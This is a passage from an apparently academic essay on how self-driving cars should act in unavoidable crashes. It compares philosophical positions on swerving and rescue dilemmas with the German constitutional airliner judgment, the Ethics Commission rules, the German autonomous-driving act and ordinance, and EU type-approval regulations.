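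That reply is less convincing if a remote operator is watching the rescue car and has a button to stop it. An operator who sees the person on the road is in much the same position as the agent in Rescue III with a hand on the cord. If the operator has to press the button, programming the car to drive on was pointless. Francis and Karhu recognise the difficulty and suggest limiting their claim to cases in which nobody can override the program. Alternatively, the earlier decision might make it permissible not to interfere, as a fair lottery can make it right to stand by an unequal result. But the operator would still have to watch the car approach a trapped person and choose not to stop it.

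## A car that cannot stop and could swerve into one person

Most philosophical writing about crashes concerns a car that, unlike the rescue car in Rockslide, cannot stop in time. Five people are on the road ahead, and the car can miss them only by swerving into a sixth. As in Rockslide, one death would prevent five, but in this swerve case the car itself is the danger to the five.

### Why staying on course may be killing

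Without the car, the five in Rockslide would still die, because the rocks have cut them off, but all six people in the swerve case would live. *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, a teaching handout, asks whether someone who had driven into five people could claim only to have let them die, which would be a strange claim. On Foot's account, the car's motion is the fatal sequence, and on Woollard's, it is part of an unbroken chain that ends in the impact. So a car that stays in its lane seems to kill the five, as Thomson said of the driver who leaves the trolley on its course. The choice is then between killing five and killing one, and Foot said a driver in that position should do the least injury he can.

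The car has no driver, which complicates the case. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, suggest that the algorithm's designer is arguably more like Thomson's bystander at the switch than like Foot's driver. If so, a designer who makes the car stay in its lane only lets the five die. The comparison is doubtful, because the designer helped to put the car on the road, whereas the bystander has nothing to do with the trolley. Even if the comparison holds, it does not rule out swerving, because most people think the bystander may turn the trolley.

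Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm gives the same result without requiring us to decide who is killing whom. As Keeling explains it, one may kill a person if the event that kills them also saves the greater number, but not if that event is merely a means to saving the greater number. Turning the car away from the five both saves them and kills the one. In Rockslide, running over the person on the road saves nobody by itself and only gets the vehicle closer to people who still need rescuing.

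So the constraint against doing harm, which requires the rescue car to stop, does not obviously require this car to stay in its lane, and may even favour swerving. An absolute rule against harming anyone does not help, because the car will break it either way. Anyone who thinks the car should hit the five needs a further reason.

### The argument from everyone's lower risk

The obvious alternative is to have cars minimise deaths. Consequentialists will like this rule, but its best-known defence, which Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller published in 2017, relies on self-interest. Hübner and White explain that defence in detail before arguing against it.

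Suppose all owners can choose whether their cars protect the occupants above all else in a crash or minimise total harm. An owner is safer with the protective setting whatever everyone else chooses, so selfish owners will choose it. Owners who would accept some risk for the greater good, but only if others do the same, will eventually choose it too. Everyone is then less safe than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude from this prisoner's dilemma that the law should impose a single setting.

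To find the right setting, they point out that people do not know where they will be in a future accident. Someone who might equally well occupy any position should want the rule that kills the fewest. The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning to defend utilitarianism. If there are *N* positions, and position *i* has utility *U*ᵢ, a person with an equal chance of each has an expected utility of

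(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

This is the average utility, so the choice that maximises the average also maximises each person's prospects. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average is 5/6 if the car swerves and 1/6 if it does not.

The same arithmetic seemed too weak to justify running someone over in Rockslide, but it is more persuasive here. The five in Rockslide need help, and they have no claim to help that requires killing somebody. The five in front of the car and the sixth person all have the same claim not to be run over. When a machine must infringe somebody's claim and the claims are equally strong, it is hard to see what is wrong with a rule that gives everyone a better chance.

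Hübner and White reply with John Harris's "survival lottery" of 1975. Whenever a doctor could save two or more patients with transplants but has no organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for their organs. The scheme is more likely to save any given person than to kill them, so the argument from self-interest supports it too, yet nearly everyone finds it appalling. But its victims die to save people from illness, as in Transplant and Rockslide, so someone could reject the lottery and still want cars to swerve. Hübner and White acknowledge that, in the car's case, Foot might see only a conflict between duties not to injure, and therefore minimise the harm.

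As in Rockslide, people may also not be equally likely to end up in each position. The British philosopher Rob Lawlor, who argued in 2022 against letting cars swerve, thinks swerving could put cautious people at greater risk. Suppose a town has ten swerve cases a year, in which fifty people die if the cars stay in their lanes and ten die if they swerve. A resident who crosses only at the lights might never be among the fifty but could easily be among the ten. Lawlor adds that people have more reason to be careful when their safety depends mainly on their own behaviour, so a rule against swerving might reduce deaths overall, though he doesn't claim to know that it would. Since staying in the lane kills four more people in each such case, the rule would have to make people much more careful to outweigh those deaths.

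Lawlor also holds that it can be rational to vote against one's own interest on moral grounds. A patient who needs a kidney can sensibly oppose a law that lets surgeons kill for organs. That is true, but it applies to swerving only if there is a moral objection to swerving, and most of the disagreement is about what that objection could be.

### Involved and uninvolved

Many people would object to a car that mounts the pavement. Hübner and White think that a car should not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement or a roadside café, even to reduce deaths, because the people there are uninvolved. Gogoll and Müller leave open in a footnote whether their rule covers pedestrians. Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller have no principled way to leave anyone out, since a person is as likely to be a bystander as to be in any other position.

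They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and do not choose between them. The first relies on Foot's distinction between negative and positive rights. Uninvolved people are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action, so they have a right not to be killed, while the others have only a right to be saved. The second relies on Thomson's 1976 paper on the trolley problem, where she suggests that people can have stronger or weaker claims depending on how they came to be where they are. In her example, five railway workmen know the track is dangerous and get extra pay for the risk. A picnicker is on the other track because the mayor invited him to lunch there and guaranteed it was safe. Thomson thinks that if the mayor is at the switch, he should let the trolley hit the workmen. Similarly, someone in a café can expect to be safe from cars and has not accepted the risks of traffic.

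The two definitions give the same answer for the café but different answers for a motorcyclist in the next lane. Under the rights-based definition, the car may not swerve into that lane, because the motorcyclist would be unaffected if the car did nothing. Under the claims-based definition, the motorcyclist is a road user like the people ahead, and the car should minimise harm among road users.

The definition based on rights is the weaker of the two. It treats the five as people who merely need saving, although the car is about to run them over. It would also forbid Thomson's bystander from turning the trolley, because the person on the side track would be unaffected if she did nothing. The definition based on claims avoids both problems and better explains why the pavement is special. In a related case, Kamm asks whether one may turn a trolley off the track, onto a slope that leads to someone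 far away from any track. Someone who accepts turning the trolley onto a side track could reasonably hesitate to turn it onto the slope.

### Lawlor's safe spaces

Lawlor asks readers to assume that the bystander may turn the trolley, but argues that cars should still stay in their lanes unless they can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. In his case Follow the Leader, a woman runs across the road in front of a car. She has judged the gap correctly and reaches the far lane, where no traffic is coming. Five friends run after her, too late for the car to stop before hitting them. A seventh person has stayed on the pavement. The car can brake but still hit the five, swerve right into the woman, or swerve left into the person on the pavement.

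Hardly anyone wants the car to swerve left. Yet if the same seven people were on three trolley tracks, with one person on each side track, there would be no obvious reason to spare the person on the left. Lawlor explains the difference by treating pavements, crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces. He extends this to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the woman who has reached the empty lane. If cars swerved to save the larger number, her friends' mistake would in effect get her killed.

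The recklessness of the five could explain both verdicts. Lawlor finds this plausible for Follow the Leader but doubts that cars could use it, since a computer can hardly tell whether someone ran into the road, fell or was pushed. In his case Freak Wind, a gust blows two pedestrians off the pavement, and he still thinks the car should not hit a third who stayed on it. Even when the fault is clear, innocent people may share the danger. For example, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car can avoid them only by swerving into a cyclist riding properly in a cycle lane. Lawlor thinks the motorcyclist is responsible for not endangering the passenger, and the car for not endangering the cyclist.

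Safe spaces limit what a car may do to save lives, but they do not require it to make those spaces as safe as possible. Lawlor's car need not ram another vehicle that is heading for the pavement. He counts the inside of the car as a safe space too, so the car should not drive off a cliff to avoid five people who have run into its path.

Lawlor's most demanding example is a version of a case from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. A truck appears in front of a car carrying five passengers. If the car stays on course, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10 per cent chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of dying. Staying on course therefore leads to 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 expected deaths, while swerving gives the pedestrian a 1 per cent chance of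 dying. Lawlor thinks the car should stay on course, because a 1 per cent chance of death is far from negligible. He compares swerving to a surgeon saving five patients with a procedure that has a 1 per cent chance of killing an unwilling sixth, which medical ethics clearly forbids.

Under the weighted rule for moderate constraints, *m* would have to be at least 180 to forbid this swerve. Some moderates would accept that number, but many people who reject Transplant would probably find it too high. The comparison with the surgeon is fair here, since the truck threatens the passengers much as illness threatens the patients. It doesn't apply when the car is about to hit five pedestrians, because the surgeon did not make anyone ill.

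Safe spaces also help least in the purest version of the swerve case, where the brakes fail and the five are on a pedestrian crossing with the lights in their favour. Lawlor counts crossings as safe spaces, so the car will enter one whether or not it swerves. His remaining argument is that people can protect themselves better when cars are predictable. That is a real advantage, but the five will die even though they did everything right.

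### Who created the danger

Lawlor avoids relying on fault because cars can't detect it. Kauppinen makes it central in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* In his case Reckless, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can avoid them only by steering at Sven, who is walking along the footpath. In Lost Runners, the three are marathon runners who jump over a barrier into the road because misleading signs have sent them off the course, and the pedestrian is Ned. Kauppinen thinks Ricky must not steer at Sven, but the driver in Lost Runners should steer at Ned.

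The difference is that the students are liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it and would not be wronged, even if they don't deserve it. In Kauppinen's view, people become liable if they voluntarily do something they could have known carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden. The runners could not have known, so they keep their rights, and where rights are equal the driver should infringe as few as possible. Lost Runners is much like Freak Wind, but Kauppinen and Lawlor give opposite verdicts. Lawlor protects Ned because of where he is, whereas Kauppinen holds that the three people and the one person all have the same right not to be hit.

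Kauppinen uses this theory to argue that self-driving cars should put their users at risk before outsiders. In one example, a freak event sends Jerry's well-maintained car towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry, unlike Janey, is liable to some degree because he chose to use a machine that could endanger others. A human driver might be allowed to save her own life, but the programmer is a third party and doesn't have that excuse. Because Jerry has been careful, his liability is low, so Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

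Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that a user like Jerry is responsible, since he did nothing that other users don't do and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. This seems right if the risk was large enough to matter when Jerry set out. But Kauppinen also says that liability isn't too much to ask of users, because their chance of dying this way is minute. The safer the cars become, the harder it is to call the risk non-negligible for outsiders but minute for users. He could answer that even a tiny risk of death to others counts when it is easy to avoid, though many people can't easily do without a car.

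The theory would also be hard for a car to apply. Kauppinen concedes that present and near-future cars cannot tell reckless students from lost runners. He sees this as a reason to limit self-driving where cars often meet pedestrians, to be weighed against the lives that automation would save. Protecting outsiders from the user does not require such distinctions, but manufacturers may not want to do it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms are unlikely to comply with ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, because they typically base their decisions on what consumers want.

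According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Kamm makes nearly the same point about liability in *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020). Nobody in the standard trolley cases is at fault for being in danger, whereas in a real crash some people may be more liable to harm than others. She also objects that many car examples bear little relation to the trolley problem. Philosophers built the trolley cases to separate particular moral distinctions, and an example in which a car must hit one group or another often tests none of them. She thinks even the question in her own 1996 ambulance example differs in important ways from those that real self-driving cars raise.

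### Leaving misfortune where it falls

The criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila reaches a stricter position than any of these philosophers. He rejects some lawyers' view that harm done in an emergency can be justified as the lesser evil, because he thinks it treats the people involved as parts of one large person. Someone might give up their car to save themselves from a serious injury, but that doesn't explain why the law should let others destroy it to save a stranger. Coca-Vila bases the law of emergencies on autonomy and solidarity. Autonomy means that people run their own lives and answer for the dangers they create, so the law may let others shift a danger back onto the person responsible for it. Solidarity requires people to put up with minor interference when much more is at stake for someone else, but it does not require anyone to die.

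In one of Coca-Vila's examples, ten young adults run recklessly across a city street, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. A car programmed to save the most lives would hit the cyclist. Under Coca-Vila's principles, it may not do so, because the cyclist did not create the danger and solidarity does not require people to give up their lives. Under a rule that criminal lawyers borrowed from Roman private law, misfortune stays with the person it falls on.

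This assumes that it is clear who was going to be harmed. Coca-Vila thinks motorway lanes settle this, because other people can expect a car to stay in its lane. But if a car without brakes is approaching people scattered over an open road, and could take many different paths, he sees no reason to favour those who happen not to be straight ahead. In his view, the duties to them are then equal, and it is permissible to fulfil either one. He considers drawing lots, but rejects a lottery that would give two pedestrians a two-thirds chance of escape and one motorcyclist a one-third chance, because it would disadvantage the motorcyclist merely for being alone. With five people on one side and one on the other, an equal lottery would lead to three deaths on average, while minimising deaths would lead to one. Ignoring the numbers may be tolerable when the alternative is to kill someone who was safe,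 but it is much harder to accept when the car has to kill somebody and nobody has a better claim to be spared.

In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) looks to Anglo-American law for guidance instead. He examines principles including the ban on intentional killing outside self-defence and the idea that some goods cannot be measured against each other.

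The views lead to different verdicts once the details vary. In the table below, "stay" means braking in lane and hitting the five. Hübner and White have two columns, one for each of their definitions.

| Who is in danger | Minimise deaths | Lawlor | Hübner and White, rights | Hübner and White, claims | Kauppinen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reckless people in the road, one person on the pavement | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
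| Five people crossing lawfully, one on the pavement | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Stay | Swerve |
| Five people crossing lawfully, one motorcyclist in the next lane | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Swerve | Swerve |
| Five people crossing lawfully, one passenger who dies if the car swerves | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Swerve | Swerve |

The rule that minimises deaths is the only one under which the car would kill the person on the pavement to save five reckless people, and this verdict is the one most likely to turn people against the rule. The case for swerving is better in the other rows, because the five have done nothing to weaken their claims and the car is what threatens them. The pavement still matters in the second row, because walkers need somewhere that cars do not go, but five deaths are a lot to accept to keep cars off it without exception.

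### Do such cases help designers?

Many writers on self-driving cars think this debate is beside the point, and their simplest objection is that the swerve case will not happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid the dilemma would also lack the control to choose its victims, while at lower speeds it could usually avoid the dilemma. Rebecca Davnall, as Nyholm reports, argues that if the brakes work, it is always safest to brake hard in a straight line. Swerving uses some of the tyres' limited grip, which leaves less for braking.

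Keeling replies that a case can be informative without ever happening. The ideal gas law describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but we can still use the law to work out how pressure and temperature are related in real gases. Similarly, an imagined crash can show whether some feature of an act, such as killing rather than letting die, makes a moral difference, and real acts can have that feature too. This reply counts against the claim that the cases are irrelevant, but it does not affect Davnall's practical advice. If she is right, a designer who wants to minimise deaths and one who agrees with Lawlor will usually both make the car brake in its lane. Their disagreement would matter mainly when the brakes have failed and the car can still steer.

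Nyholm and Smids, and separately Noah Goodall, objected in 2016 that trolley cases stipulate what will happen, whereas designers deal in risks. Nyholm and Smids added that the cases leave out moral and legal responsibility. Keeling grants that no set of imagined cases covers everything that matters, but denies that this makes what they do cover irrelevant. On risk, his answer uses the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. A car should choose the act with the highest value of

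Σ *cr*(*ω*) × *u*(*x*),

where *cr*(*ω*) is how likely the car takes a possible state of the world *ω* to be, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of the outcome *x* that the act would have in that state. Uncertainty affects the first term. Trolley cases help to settle the second, for example by showing whether a death that the car causes should count for more than a death that it allows. Nobody can calculate expected value without first deciding what is valuable.

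This suits moderate deontologists who give harm done a heavier weight. It suits Lawlor less well, because he forbids any non-negligible risk to people in safe spaces however much good it would do, and a sum of weighted outcomes does not naturally contain such a limit. His different answer to Nyholm and Smids is that anyone who thinks probability or responsibility matters can construct a case that includes it, as he does with his truck example. Lawlor thinks trolley cases are closer to laboratory experiments, which vary one thing at a time, and that the critics mistake them for models, which ought to resemble the road. Kamm had made the same point in a passage that Keeling quotes. The swerve case supports it, because anyone who treated Rockslide as a model of that case would get the wrong answer, but comparing the two shows how much depends on where the danger comes from.

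The objection from engineering is more serious. Anyone who proposes a rule such as "swerve if it saves more people" assumes that somebody writes rules for the car to follow. Himmelreich points out that much of modern AI instead learns from data, using neural networks with no explicit rules. Heather Roff argues that self-driving cars plan by estimating uncertain states and expected rewards, which is nothing like choosing between two tracks. John Basl and Jeff Behrends similarly argue that, with machine learning, engineers choose the training methods and the data but do not decide in advance how the car will respond to each possible crash.

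Keeling concedes most of this. He thinks the objection is decisive against philosophers who want to turn verdicts about cases directly into crash algorithms, partly because a car will seldom know how many people are in danger or how likely each is to survive. But he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A utilitarian can think that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness without wanting people to make decisions by calculating happiness. Similarly, an account of what makes a car's behaviour right can guide engineers in deciding what to train for and test, even if the car never consults it. For instance, engineers who penalise all collisions equally in training have taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether hitting someone on the pavement is worse than hitting someone in the road.

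Himmelreich's remaining objection is political. He thinks that because people disagree about morality and a rule for cars needs broad acceptance, society needs a compromise between its members' values rather than a philosopher's verdict. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is sufficient. He argues that even if most people wanted cars to follow an immoral rule, its immorality would be a reason to reject it. He adds that the public already accepts laws, such as those against theft and murder, that rest partly on moral arguments.

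Some critics object to the examples themselves. Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison, asked whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one, said the proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks her answer is more sensible than most of what philosophers say about such cases. For cars, her answer suggests lower speeds near crossings and a second braking system, which would probably save more lives than any rule about swerving. But if both braking systems fail, the car will still hit somebody. Nyholm, one of the early sceptics, now thinks the comparison with trolleys is bound to be useful, if only because working out where it fails is a good way to find out what matters in a real crash.

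## Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

Lawmakers have to decide what self-driving cars may do even though philosophers disagree. The research service of Germany's federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) considers Germany a pioneer in legislation on automated driving. German lawmakers also started from an unusually strict position, because the country's constitutional court had already ruled on whether the state may kill some innocent people to save others.

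### The airliner judgment

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he eventually landed. Parliament passed an Aviation Security Act in 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was going to use to kill people, if nothing else could avert the danger. Six people challenged the law, arguing that they often flew and could one day be on board such an aircraft.

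The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the power void for two reasons. First, the constitution, known as the Basic Law, did not let the armed forces use military weapons in responding to a disaster. Second, shooting down a hijacked plane would violate the human dignity of its passengers and crew. Parliament can limit the right to life by statute, but no statute may violate human dignity, which the court held generally rules out turning a person into a "mere object" of the state. The people on the plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shot them down to protect people on the ground, it would be treating them as objects in its rescue operation, as the hijackers had already done in their attack.

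Suppose a hijacked plane is carrying one innocent passenger towards a building with five people inside. The minister faces something very close to a Rockslide-type dilemma. Shooting the plane down kills the passenger, and holding fire lets the five die in an attack that the state did not start. The court held that the law may not permit the minister to shoot. This is stricter than the usual verdict on Rockslide, since the person on the road will live if the driver stops, whereas the passenger will probably die in the crash anyway. The court rejected the argument that such passengers are doomed, because life and dignity have the same protection however little time someone has left, and because in practice nobody can be sure that the passengers are beyond saving.

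The court also rejected other defences of the law. It called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it refused to regard them as part of the weapon. Perhaps the most important defence was that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court agreed that the state has this duty, but held that it may fulfil it only by constitutional means. This is much like Foot's view that a claim not to be killed usually outweighs even a real claim to help.

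The court wrote that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others". A supporter of double effect could object that their deaths are not a means to anything, because the air force only needs to destroy the plane, and shooting it down would work just as well if it were empty. The court saw no dignity objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft. So the court's idea of using someone as a means is broader than the one in double effect, and in practice it works as a constraint against doing harm.

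The constraint protects only the innocent. The court held that if everyone on board is an attacker, human dignity does not forbid shooting down the plane, because the attackers created the danger and could end it by giving up. Kauppinen's theory of liability gives the same result for much the same reason.

Under the judgment, no number of lives saved on the ground would justify the shot, but the court left open whether people might have to give up their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself. It also declined to decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway, so a person might escape punishment for an act that no statute may authorise.

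### The Ethics Commission's compromise

In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published twenty non-binding rules the following year. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge who had not sat on the airliner case. The other thirteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

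The commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas, for example by improving the brakes or keeping the cars to traffic environments they can handle. When harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 requires the car to damage property or hurt animals rather than injure people. Rule 8 deals with choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these choices depend too much on the situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

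Rule 8 also draws on a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and being to blame. The commission explained that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. Courts judge blame afterwards, in light of the circumstances. A programmer who writes a rule months before any accident does not have to choose in a split second, so if the killing is unlawful, it is hard to see what would excuse the programmer.

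Rule 9 starts by banning any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. The remaining three parts matter more for Rockslide-type dilemmas:

- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- Those involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

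The commission knew that the ban on offsetting was in tension with the allowance for general programming. It accepted that lawmakers should observe the airliner judgment, while noting that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it. But it thought that programming a car was different, because nobody knows at that stage who will be hurt. A program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance but makes everyone safer.

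This is again the argument that the rule lowers everyone's risk, and it does not separate the car from the airliner as well as the commission supposed. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either. The complainants were frequent flyers who could equally have been working in a tower that a hijacker attacked. If passengers on such planes nearly always die anyway, the power to shoot the planes down may have made everybody slightly safer, and the court still struck it down. A defender of the commission could reply that a minister would have had to make a fresh decision about particular people, whereas nobody decides anything when a programmed car crashes. That difference is real, but it concerns who decides and when, and the court objected to parliament making such killings lawful at all.

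The vaccination comparison also has a problem, because each vaccinated person gets some protection from their own injection, even if they are one of the few it harms, whereas nobody benefits from a car being programmed to hit them to save others.

The commission left room for general programming, but it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed killing or seriously injuring people with automated vehicles as wrong "without exception" and denied that anyone has a duty of solidarity to die for others. However, it seemed reasonable to the commission to demand the course that kills the fewest people if several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. The members did not reach a consensus on this point and called for further research.

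The commission gave no example of such a case. Coca-Vila's example of a car without brakes heading for people scattered over an open road would fit. Whether the swerve case fits is less clear, because the sixth person is safe until the car turns.

### Does Rule 9 hold together?

In one swerve case, five people are crossing lawfully and the sixth person is a motorcyclist in the next lane. If the car turns because five is more than one, that looks like the offsetting that Rule 9 forbids. But software that minimises the number of people injured would make the same turn, and such software may be justifiable under Rule 9.

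Applying the ban during the crash and the allowance to the programming beforehand would leave the ban without effect, because a programmed car makes no new choice during the crash. The commission suggested another way to reconcile the two, in which the death is a legal wrong but the manufacturer is not liable for it. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, that is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. The comparison is weak for the swerve case, because the airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that turns into the motorcyclist to save five people has done what its designers intended. It is difficult to maintain that the result is wrong without exception but that the decision to program it was justified.

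The protection of uninvolved people does not cover the motorcyclist, who is probably involved in creating the risks of mobility just by riding. It would presumably cover someone on the pavement. One could therefore read Rule 9 as requiring cars to minimise injuries among road users without ever sacrificing outsiders. That reading would be consistent, and close to the claims-based definition in Hübner and White, but the ban on offsetting would then make no difference in the swerve case.

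The commission was clear that nobody is obliged to give up their life for others in this way, but in Rockslide the ban is the only part of Rule 9 that would reliably stop the car. Programming cars to drive on could still lower everyone's risk equally beforehand, which is the commission's condition for justified programming. The person on the road might also be a stranded motorist, who may not count as uninvolved.

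The allowance therefore has to override the ban in the swerve case, or it permits little more than good brakes and harmless manoeuvres, but it must not override the ban in Rockslide. Both results are possible if designers may reduce the number of people the car itself injures but may not have it injure anyone to save people from another danger. The commission did not state this condition, but it fits the wording of Rule 9, which concerns "unavoidable accident situations", since the car in Rockslide can avoid an accident by stopping. Some members might still reject this reading because it lets a car kill the motorcyclist, and they could cite the statement that such killing is always wrong.

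The commission's own report describes a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. The car can either drive over the cliff with its occupant or risk killing the children. The commission held that the state may not require users to sacrifice their lives, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent others. It also held that those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If the children count as uninvolved, the car seems to have no permissible option, unless staying on the road does not count as sacrificing them, which is hard to argue if the car runs them over. The commission used the example to ask whether anyone should make such decisions for people in advance, and it did not say what the car should do.

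### The German act and its ordinance

Most of Rule 9 did not become law. The relevant clause appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill for the act on autonomous driving that parliament passed that year. The clause requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one kind of legally protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal features.

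The clause expressly includes only one part of Rule 9, the ban on distinguishing people by personal features. It does not ban offsetting, expressly permit minimising injuries, or specially protect uninvolved people. The number of people in a group is not a personal feature of anyone in it, so the wording does not stop a car from counting. The duty to reduce harm might even favour counting, since one death is less harm than five. But German courts have to interpret statutes in line with the Basic Law, and a court guided by the airliner judgment might refuse to read the clause as permission to kill one person to save five. The clause also does not distinguish between a danger that a car creates by turning and one that it creates by continuing.

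Lawmakers may have had good reason to leave numbers out. Under the airliner judgment, parliament may not make it lawful to kill innocent people for the sake of others, and a statute requiring cars to hit the smaller group would come close to that. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, raises the concern that letting algorithms decide about life and death could look like approval of the view that some lives are worth less than others. This objection is strong against a car that prefers the young to the old, but weaker against one that considers only how many people are in each group, because that car gives every life the same weight and would hit the motorcyclist only because the motorcyclist is alone.

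The bill is much clearer about Rockslide. A person called the technical supervisor can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres when it gets stuck. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, whether in traffic or uninvolved, the car must reject it and enter a safe state. A rescue car would therefore have to reject an order to drive over the person on the road to save five people further on. The clause makes no exception for orders that would save more lives than they endanger.

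The bill, however, treats emergency vehicles differently. The government wanted public bodies to be able to approve their own vehicles for the police, the armed forces, and fire and rescue services, because these operate under special conditions. A driverless ambulance might therefore be exempt from some of the ordinary requirements, but the constitution would still apply. If the state ran the ambulance, the airliner judgment would apply to it more directly than to a private car.

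The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry) set out the technical details in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that implements the act. A car must avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that does not endanger other road users, uninvolved third parties or its own occupants. This provision does not require the turn in the swerve case, since that would endanger the motorcyclist, but it does not forbid it either. Another section requires the car to detect people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all the interests affected, and choose a manoeuvre that fits the result. A manufacturer could cite that section to defend a car that turns, and the provision on harmless swerves to defend one that stays in its lane.

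The ordinance also covers danger to the people in the car. If the car can avert this danger only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. This rule can be read in two ways, which give different answers in Lawlor's truck case, where a swerve would spare five passengers a large risk but expose a pedestrian to a small one. The car may swerve if the rule means that each life counts equally, but must stay on course if the rule means that a car may not move danger from its passengers onto someone else. The ordinance mentions uninvolved third parties alongside road users and treats them alike, so a pedestrian on the pavement gets no better protection than a motorcyclist.

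### European, UN and British rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles across the EU and closely resembles the German rules. A vehicle must give the highest priority to protecting human life. It must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. If it must put one life or another at risk, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives above those of people outside.

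Again, the regulation has no rule about numbers of people or about acting versus not acting. "Minimise risks" suggests adding risks up, but the regulation does not specify whether a car may raise one person's risk to lower the total. Under the regulation, the car should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. This presumably refers to things like a cyclist's lack of a metal shell, not the cyclist's age. But frail people are also more vulnerable, so this duty could conflict with the ban on considering personal characteristics.

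Later documents have not settled the matter. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide for manufacturers and approval authorities, gives no guidance on the requirements for critical situations, which contain these clauses. It does discuss the regulation's example of an overall safety target, one death per ten million hours of operation. Such a target limits the rate of deaths, however they happen. Because swerve cases are so rare, a car that always stays in its lane and a car that always hits the smaller group could both meet it.

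The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the clauses on unavoidable risk unchanged. Most of the changes concern cars that park themselves, which may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone in or crossing their path. Lawmakers could require the car to stop at such speeds, and the Ethics Commission had hoped designers would make stopping possible elsewhere too.

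The table shows how the German and EU texts apply to a car that cannot stop in time and to a rescue car that can.

| Text | Turning away from five into one | Driving over one to rescue five |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017 (advice) | Forbidden as offsetting, but perhaps allowed as general programming | Forbidden |
| Bundesregierung's bill, 2021 | No rule on numbers, but a duty to reduce harm | The car must refuse an order to do it |
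| Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, 2022 | Not required and not expressly forbidden | The car must brake |
| European Commission's regulation, 2022 | No rule on numbers, but a duty to minimise risks | The car must brake |

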